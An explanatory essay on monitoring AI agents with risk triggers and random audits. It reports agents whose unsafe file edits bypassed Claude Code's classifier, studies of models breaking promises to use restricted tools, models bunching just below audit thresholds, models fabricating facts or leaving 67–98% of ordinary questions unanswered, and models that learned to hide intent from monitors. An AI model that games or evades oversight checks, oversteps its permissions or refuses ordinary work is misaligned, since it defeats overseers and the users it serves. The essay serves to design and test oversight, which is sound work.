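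| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked the action | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 |
| Action skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0% (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). In 51 of these cases the action never reached the classifier, and in the other 64 the classifier examined the action and allowed it.

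The coverage errors occurred because Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. Such edits and file writes made up 93 of the 253 actions, or 36.8%. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored files to remove the entry. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier. Of the 84 unsafe actions in the file-deletion tasks, 78 went through, and 49 of those were edits.

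All the code branch deletions went through Git commands, which the classifier checks, so the 17 of 22 unsafe deletions it allowed were errors of judgment. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts more to the size of an operation than to whether the user authorized it. It scrutinized commands that deleted many branches at once, but rarely those that deleted a single branch belonging to somebody else. The evidence for this is weak, because the mix of tasks also changed with the number of targets.

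The two kinds of error need different remedies. A perfect classifier would still have missed the 51 unsafe edits, or 36% of the unsafe actions, because edits were never sent to it. Sending every edit to the existing classifier wouldn't be enough either. If it were as accurate on edits as on commands, it would catch about 15 of the 51, lowering the overall miss rate only to about 70%, and it would block about 13 of the 42 safe edits.

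### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

Anthropic's figure for missed overreach is 17%, which differs from Ji and colleagues' figure mainly because the two tests used different harmful actions. Ji and colleagues placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, so that the agent could easily pick the wrong one and the classifier could easily miss the mistake. They stress that their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's and doesn't contradict it. If one in ten of a team's harmful actions were like those in Ji and colleagues' test and the rest were like those in Anthropic's, auto mode would miss about 23% of them.

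Anthropic measured the 17% on the 52 actions that somebody had refused or flagged, so Ji and colleagues aren't quite right to describe it as a rate on production traffic. Because of that selection, the figure is open to verification bias and is probably too low for overreach in general.

The 81% is probably too high for ordinary work, both because the requests were ambiguous and because the environments were simulated, so removing an entry from a file counted as deleting the stored object. In many real projects that edit would delete nothing, but it could do real damage where configuration files control live systems, which is common in infrastructure work. The test used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each prompt once. A second model labeled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

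Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, but permitted file operations inside the working directory still skipped it in version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, which *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) used.

### Keeping a guarantee while checking at random

A team could use continuous random checks to decide how lenient its trigger can be. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method of this kind for language models that answer questions in places such as hospitals. The system releases an answer only if its confidence score passes a threshold. The method is designed to keep the share of released answers that are wrong below a limit α at all times, even while the model is being updated.

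For each possible threshold, the program keeps a running score that starts at 1. Whenever it checks an answer that the threshold would release, it updates the score:

- If the answer is right, it multiplies the score by 1 + λα.
- If the answer is wrong, it multiplies the score by 1 − λ(1 − α).

Here λ is the size of the bet that the threshold is safe. With a limit of 5% and λ = 0.5, a right answer multiplies the score by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525, so one error cancels about 26 right answers. If the threshold's true error rate is at or above 5%, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches 20, the program can accept the threshold with 95% confidence. This takes about 121 right answers in a row, compared with 60 under the rule of three, but the team can look at the score after every answer, and an occasional error doesn't end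 the test. The full method also adjusts λ as it goes and divides the permitted chance of error among all the thresholds it tests.

Khosravi and Huo prove that the guarantee still holds if the program checks only a random fraction π of the answers. Weighting each checked answer by 1/π keeps the average correct but requires smaller bets. The expected time to accept a threshold can be up to 1/π times as long. They tested this on math problems with a limit of 40%, in 20 runs of 2,000 answers.

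| Share checked | Answers before first acceptance | Checks made by then | Share released | Runs that crossed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 92.8% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 69 | 86.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 62 | 70.6% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 70 | 46.7% | 6 of 20 |

The third column, calculated from the first two, hardly changes. The program needs about as many checks as before but takes longer to collect them. It releases nothing until it accepts a threshold, so with 10% checking it withheld about the first 700 answers. An overseer could similarly send every action to a full check until the random checks justify a more lenient trigger.

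In the last column, the number of runs that crossed the limit rises from 1 to 6 as checking becomes sparser. Some crossings are consistent with the theorem, which holds with high probability and allows a margin above the limit that shrinks as the system releases more answers. But the increase suggests that sparse checking makes crossings more likely, as well as taking more time.

For agents too, the random checks have to include actions that the trigger would let through, which an ordinary trigger never examines. They also have to include actions that the current threshold holds back, because otherwise the team has no evidence for relaxing it. The guarantee covers only what the check can measure, though, and Khosravi and Huo used checks with definite answers, such as whether a number matched. A 40% limit is also far higher than an overseer would accept for destructive actions. With a limit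 of 0.1% and λ = 0.5, a threshold would need about 6,000 clean checks in a row, which would take about 60,000 actions if 10% were checked.

### Harm that no single step contains

An audit that judges each action alone can also miss harm caused by a combination of actions. Suppose an agent renames several code branches to begin with "old", and an hour later runs an approved cleanup script that deletes every branch whose name begins that way. Each action looks harmless, but together they destroy a colleague's work. Even auditing all 10,000 actions this way would find nothing.

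*SEAM* (2026) is a benchmark built entirely from cases like this. The user's instruction and every screen the agent sees are harmless on their own, but a careful reader could combine them and see that the final step would hurt the person it is meant to help. Each task is paired with a version in which one fact is different and the same step is safe, so an agent can't do well just by refusing.

*StepSafe* (2026) concludes that a monitor has to look back at earlier actions, because risk can build up over steps that each look harmless. But doing this at every step gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless 100-step runs. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a monitor that judged reasoning step by step did worse than one that read the finished record,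 partly for this reason. The step-by-step monitor also had less context at each decision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated judgments.

Auditors measuring how often harm occurs don't need to decide before each step, so they can draw whole sessions at random and read each from beginning to end. The rule of three then applies to sessions. Showing that fewer than 1% of sessions contain harm takes 300 clean sessions, or 15,000 actions if each session has 50. Auditing single actions takes less work, but 300 actions from six sessions provide much less evidence than 300 from separate sessions, because actions in the same session tend to go wrong together.

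### When an old threshold stops being right

Even a good measurement goes out of date when the agent, its tasks or its users change. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives an example from monitoring for attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries. Thresholds set on early weeks should have raised a false alarm in 1% of later attack-free weeks, but did so in 12%. Some users in the later weeks behaved more extremely than any in the early weeks.

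A team will notice that kind of drift because the number of flags rises. An increase in misses is much harder to see. If the number of harmful unflagged actions in the example doubled from 99 to 198, the trigger could still flag 100 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the review records would look the same. A monthly audit of 300 unflagged actions would find about 6 harmful ones instead of 3. But even if the true average were still 3, an audit would find 6 or more about 8% of the time by chance, so one month with 6 is only weak evidence that misses have increased.

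Some tests for drift need no new labels. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a check for a classifier that stays fixed while the model underneath it changes. The team stores a set of harmless examples, rescores them after each update, and uses the average and spread of the new scores to estimate how many would now cross the old threshold. This takes little work, but it estimates only false alarms. To detect an increase in misses, the team would also have to store known harmful actions and rescore them. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a continuous test of whether predicted probabilities still match outcomes. It raises an alarm for both improvement and deterioration, so someone has to check which way the predictions moved.

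Updating the threshold automatically can make matters worse. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a simulated robot is about to fail.

| Threshold updated after | Failing runs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 94.1% | 8.2% |
| Every run | 29.4% | 0.5% |

When the data included failures, the monitor presumably treated their high risk scores as normal. An oversight team would make the same mistake if it reset its trigger each month using all unflagged actions as examples of safe behavior, because those include harmful actions the trigger missed. The robotics researchers knew which runs had succeeded, but a team overseeing an agent knows which actions were safe only if somebody has checked them.

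Khosravi and Huo handle drift by discarding every accepted threshold at fixed intervals and starting again. Each restart takes about 100 to 400 answers, and they suggest one every 1,000 to 2,000 answers, or every 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly. Restarting takes many more checks when harm is rare. If a new version of the agent arrives every two months and each version takes 10,000 actions, a team that audits every action and finds no harm can show only that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 3,300 before it has to start again.

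## Can a trigger be gamed?

A threshold can also become wrong because harmful behavior adapts to it. In the earlier example with 10 harmful actions among 10,000, the trigger flags 9 of the 10. Suppose 6 of those 9 change just enough to score below the cut-off. Reviewers then find 3 harmful actions instead of 9, and 7 run unchecked instead of 1. Someone who reads only the review records is likely to conclude that the agent has become safer.

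### Outsiders, training and operators

An outsider can game a trigger by shaping what the agent sees. Someone who writes a web page or file that the agent reads can influence both which action it takes and how risky that action looks to a model that scores it. Outsiders usually risk little by trying many times, and they may tire a human reviewer with harmless requests.

Training can push an agent toward unflagged behavior even if the agent doesn't plan to avoid flags. If developers subtract reward for each flag, training strengthens whatever behavior led to fewer flags. Some of that behavior will be safer, but some may be equally harmful in ways the trigger doesn't detect. Flags can also lower reward without anyone deciding to penalize them, such as when a flag blocks an action that the agent needed to finish a task and earn its reward.

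The operator (the person or team running the agent) can loosen the rule to avoid delay, even without bad intent. For example, many users of coding agents write broad "allow" rules.

### Why auditing only some reports can work

Economists have studied partial checking for decades, mostly in firms and tax offices. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that raises money from an investor. Only the firm knows how much its project earned, unless the investor pays for an audit. Among rules that fix in advance which reports lead to an audit, the best one resembles ordinary debt. The firm owes an agreed amount, and the investor audits only if the firm says it can't pay.

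This works because the firm can avoid the audit only by paying in full. Townsend shows that whenever there is no audit, the payment has to be the same whatever the firm's true earnings, because the firm would otherwise choose the smallest payment on offer. A trigger for an agent's actions usually lacks this property. An agent can avoid the check by making a deletion look like routine cleanup, without giving anything up.

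Townsend also found that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. In an example with two levels of earnings, the investor audits only some reports of low earnings, chosen at random. The firm spends less on audits but still has reason to report honestly, because it would be left with nothing if caught in a false report. Townsend did not work out the best random scheme in general, but noted that bank inspections and companies' checks on their own divisions are already partly random.

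### How often does a check have to happen?

The simplest *inspection game* gives the answer. Suppose that a violation brings a gain g if nobody notices it and a loss F if an audit catches it. If each action has a probability a of an audit, and audits never miss a violation, the expected gain from violating is:

(1 − a) × g − a × F

The expected gain from a violation is zero when the audit rate a equals g / (g + F), and negative when a is higher. If F is nine times g, the gain reaches zero at an audit rate of 10%.

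If the threshold is fixed and public, the probability of review, a, is zero for everything below it. The expected gain there is g whatever the penalty F, so raising F has no effect on anyone who can stay below the threshold.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control inspections and a version of it for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare, or pays a fine instead if an inspector comes. Dodging therefore stops saving money on average once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. The average chance of a check in Munich was roughly at this level, and the model predicts that the fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they covered only about half. One reason, according to Avenhaus, is that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors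 in time. The passengers most likely to cheat therefore faced a lower chance of a check than the average passenger.

Real checks also miss some violations. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies for agents that respond strategically, but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem. In the simple game, we only have to divide the audit rate by the check's sensitivity to account for missed violations.

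| Loss if caught | Check never misses | Check catches 90% | Check catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Not possible | Not possible |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 56% | Not possible |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 11% | 74% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 1.1% | 7.4% |

"Not possible" means that the agent benefits from a violation even if every action is audited. The last column uses the share of dangerous commands that people stopped in Anthropic's experiment. False alarms would raise all these rates because they penalize honest actions too.

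A larger penalty may not reduce violations if the auditor decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks it, calls this the "paradox of penalties". With the deletion example's figures and a perfect five-minute check, an audit is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above 0.5%. When violations are rarer than that, the auditor stops checking and violations rise again, so the rate settles at 0.5% whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty F from 9 to 99 times the gain only lets the auditor cut the audit rate from 10% to 1%.

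A team can avoid the paradox by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. This qualifies the earlier rule that a check is worthless if its result can't change the decision. That rule assumes p is fixed, but an audit that people expect can lower p, and the violations it prevents don't appear in its results.

### How people respond to a public line

Spain has a tax unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same tax rates, but the unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the tax authority. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied firms' accounts from 1995 to 2007 and found more firms just below €6 million than expected from a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the distribution, a pattern economists call *bunching*.

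Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that firms reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. The firms that bunched reduced it by between €276,000 and €520,000. Their reported costs suggest that at least some of them hid revenue instead of selling less. Bunching was strongest in sectors whose sales leave a clear paper trail. Extra auditors can discover the most in those sectors, so a more effective check gives people more reason to avoid it.

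Czech officials could stay below a limit more easily because they estimated each contract's value themselves. A 2006 reform let them choose which firms to invite when the estimate was below a new limit, instead of opening the bidding to everyone. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts bunched just below the limits. Manipulated contracts were also three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners.

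An early draft of the study, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), reports that after the reform, the number of contracts in the narrow band just below the limit rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. By a rough calculation, manipulation affected 11% of the contracts awarded under the simpler procedure. Corruption may have been a motive, but officials may also have wanted to save their organization time or avoid the work of an open competition. An operator who rates a task as low-risk so that it can run overnight may have similar motives, and a trigger that relies on this rating has the same weakness as the Czech limits.

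People can also learn how a check works. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial in Chile that sent inspectors to vendors who were illegally selling hake during a ban, and used mystery shoppers to see what was still for sale. Inspections worked less well when they were frequent or followed a predictable schedule, because vendors learned to exploit loopholes. According to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, enforcement reduced the availability of visible hake by more than 60%, but some vendors hid the fish, or froze it and claimed to have bought it before the ban. An evaluation that counted only visible fish would have overstated the success.

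A team can test for bunching on its own trigger by comparing the number of actions just below the cut-off with the number in neighboring bands, or with the number before it introduced the cut-off. This could reveal an agent or operator that regularly keeps its actions just below the cut-off, but it can't reveal a few attacks. If the team expects 160 actions in the band, the count will typically vary by about 13 through chance alone, so the 6 harmful actions in the opening example would not stand out.

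### Does this carry over to AI agents?

The Spanish firms and Czech officials knew the threshold and gained by staying below it. An AI agent can end up below a threshold without knowing it exists, because training can select for behavior that avoids flags. Deterring an agent is also harder than deterring a firm or an official, since a penalty works only if it changes what the agent does next.

A deployed agent whose model no longer learns may face no penalty for a refused command. F is then zero, and only a perfect check on every action removes the gain from a violation. Anonymous outsiders are equally hard to penalize. Operators can lose access or their jobs, so audits can deter them from loosening rules, much as audits deter tax evasion. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems something to lose as well. Developers would fulfill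 preferences that are easy to satisfy, and would stop if they noticed the system acting dangerously. This would deter the system only if it valued having those preferences fulfilled more than what it could gain from the dangerous act, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it.

A penalty during training can change a model's behavior directly, but the model may learn to follow the penalty instead of the purpose behind it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took saved stages of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each stage on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company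 leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
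| Late | 87% | 9% |

In later stages, the model also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, on average across 14 evaluations. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between users, company leaders and a fictional EU law.

The study shows that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might respond well to penalties when it expects a check but behave worse when it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against misbehavior may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. However, the study provides no direct evidence about triggers. Every copy learned from the documents what the grader wanted, and no system checked some actions while leaving others unchecked, so the models had no cut-off to stay below. The stages included no safety training, and Højmark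 and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models using an imperfect reward model's scores for their answers. For some answers, an audit replaced this score with a score from two stronger reward models and subtracted a fine if the original was far too high. In the targeted version, the audit examined an answer only when the first reward model scored it much higher than another model of similar size did.

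Wang and colleagues found that models trained with targeted audits gave 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The confidence interval for the 3.7% is 0.1% to 7.5%, so the evidence is weak, and they call it a first sign. The models only wrote text, and the violation was an overrated answer, not a destructive action. But the result suggests that training alone can produce this bunching below the threshold.

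Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, which were barely better than none. With the average fine held constant, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the models' win rate in comparisons by about 4 percentage points. A simple inspection game can't explain this, but a penalty that reaches only one answer in 50 probably gives training too few examples to learn from. In the Chile trial, frequent inspections did worse, probably because fish vendors could discover loopholes in them, whereas the audits in training used a better model to score the whole answer. More frequent checks may therefore help unless the check has loopholes, in which case they may teach evasion.

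Wang and colleagues also found that models learned whatever behavior the imperfect scorer rewarded. One reward model favored confident detail, and the models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Another favored a show of diligence, and the two groups of models trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. If a trigger feeds into the reward, an agent might similarly learn to disguise risky work or to avoid useful work that tends to set off the trigger.

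### What makes a trigger harder to game

Random audits give every action some chance of being checked, even if it falls below the trigger's threshold. In the opening example, auditing 10% of the roughly 9,900 unflagged actions would take 33 hours at two minutes each, while checking the flagged ones would take less than four. If the audits happened before the actions and caught every violation, they would prevent about a tenth of the harm from unflagged actions. They would prevent more only if a penalty also deterred violations. With a penalty 99 times the gain from a violation, auditing 1% of unflagged actions would be enough to deter violations and would take just over three hours.

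Wang and colleagues found random audits as efficient per audit as targeted ones, which favors random audits where gaming is likely. When harm is rare and the agent hasn't adapted to the trigger, a good trigger still finds far more harm per check than random audits do, so a team would normally want both. The team can publish its audit rate as long as nobody can predict which actions it will select. Avenhaus adds that inspectors should look more often where a violation is more profitable. A trigger with a fixed cut-off may also be easier to protect with audits than a queue that always takes the 100 riskiest actions. This is an analogy from *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), which studies people who might lie to get a benefit. The best audit policy there is simple when everyone above a cut-off gets the benefit, but much harder to find when only a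 fixed number of people can.

Judging an action's effects instead of its wording removes another opportunity to game the trigger. For example, if a program counts the shared code branches with unmerged work, the count is the same however anyone describes the command. The agent's choice of tool also shouldn't matter, as it did in Ji and colleagues' stress test, where unsafe edits skipped Claude Code's classifier. The team should measure the effects itself, since the Czech limits failed partly because officials supplied the estimates. But the team can't measure some effects in advance, such as how people will react to a message, and a series of small effects can add up to a large one.

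An agent has less opportunity to influence a check that doesn't read its justifications. Townsend's model supports this design, because an unverified claim shouldn't earn the person making it a better outcome. Claude Code's classifier works this way, although it loses useful context as a result. The agent still writes the commands that the classifier reads, so it keeps some influence over the check.

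An agent can't get around a fixed prohibition by keeping a score below a threshold or persuading a reviewer, but the prohibition also blocks harmless actions. In the deletion example, blocking is better than the five-minute check only when p is above 11.8%, but that threshold would fall to 3.3% if gaming reduced the check's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. A prohibition therefore makes most sense for actions that are rarely needed and that somebody has a reason to disguise. It must also be protected from changes by a hurried operator, for example by requiring a second person's approval.

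Developers can test these defenses with simulated attacks, but a clean score on a fixed attack set does not cover attacks outside it.

Keeping the trigger out of the training reward helps it remain a useful warning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which training against a monitor that read models' reasoning taught the models to hide their intent. But if flags never affect the reward, they can't deter anything during training. Developers can avoid part of this conflict by fully checking a random sample of actions and penalizing only the harm those checks confirm. The agent then gains nothing by scoring just below the trigger's cut-off, but training will reward it for fooling the full check, so that check has to be much harder to fool than the trigger. Developers also have to keep flags from influencing their own choices. If they train several versions of an agent and release the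 one with the fewest flags, they are selecting for unflagged behavior even though no flag entered the reward.
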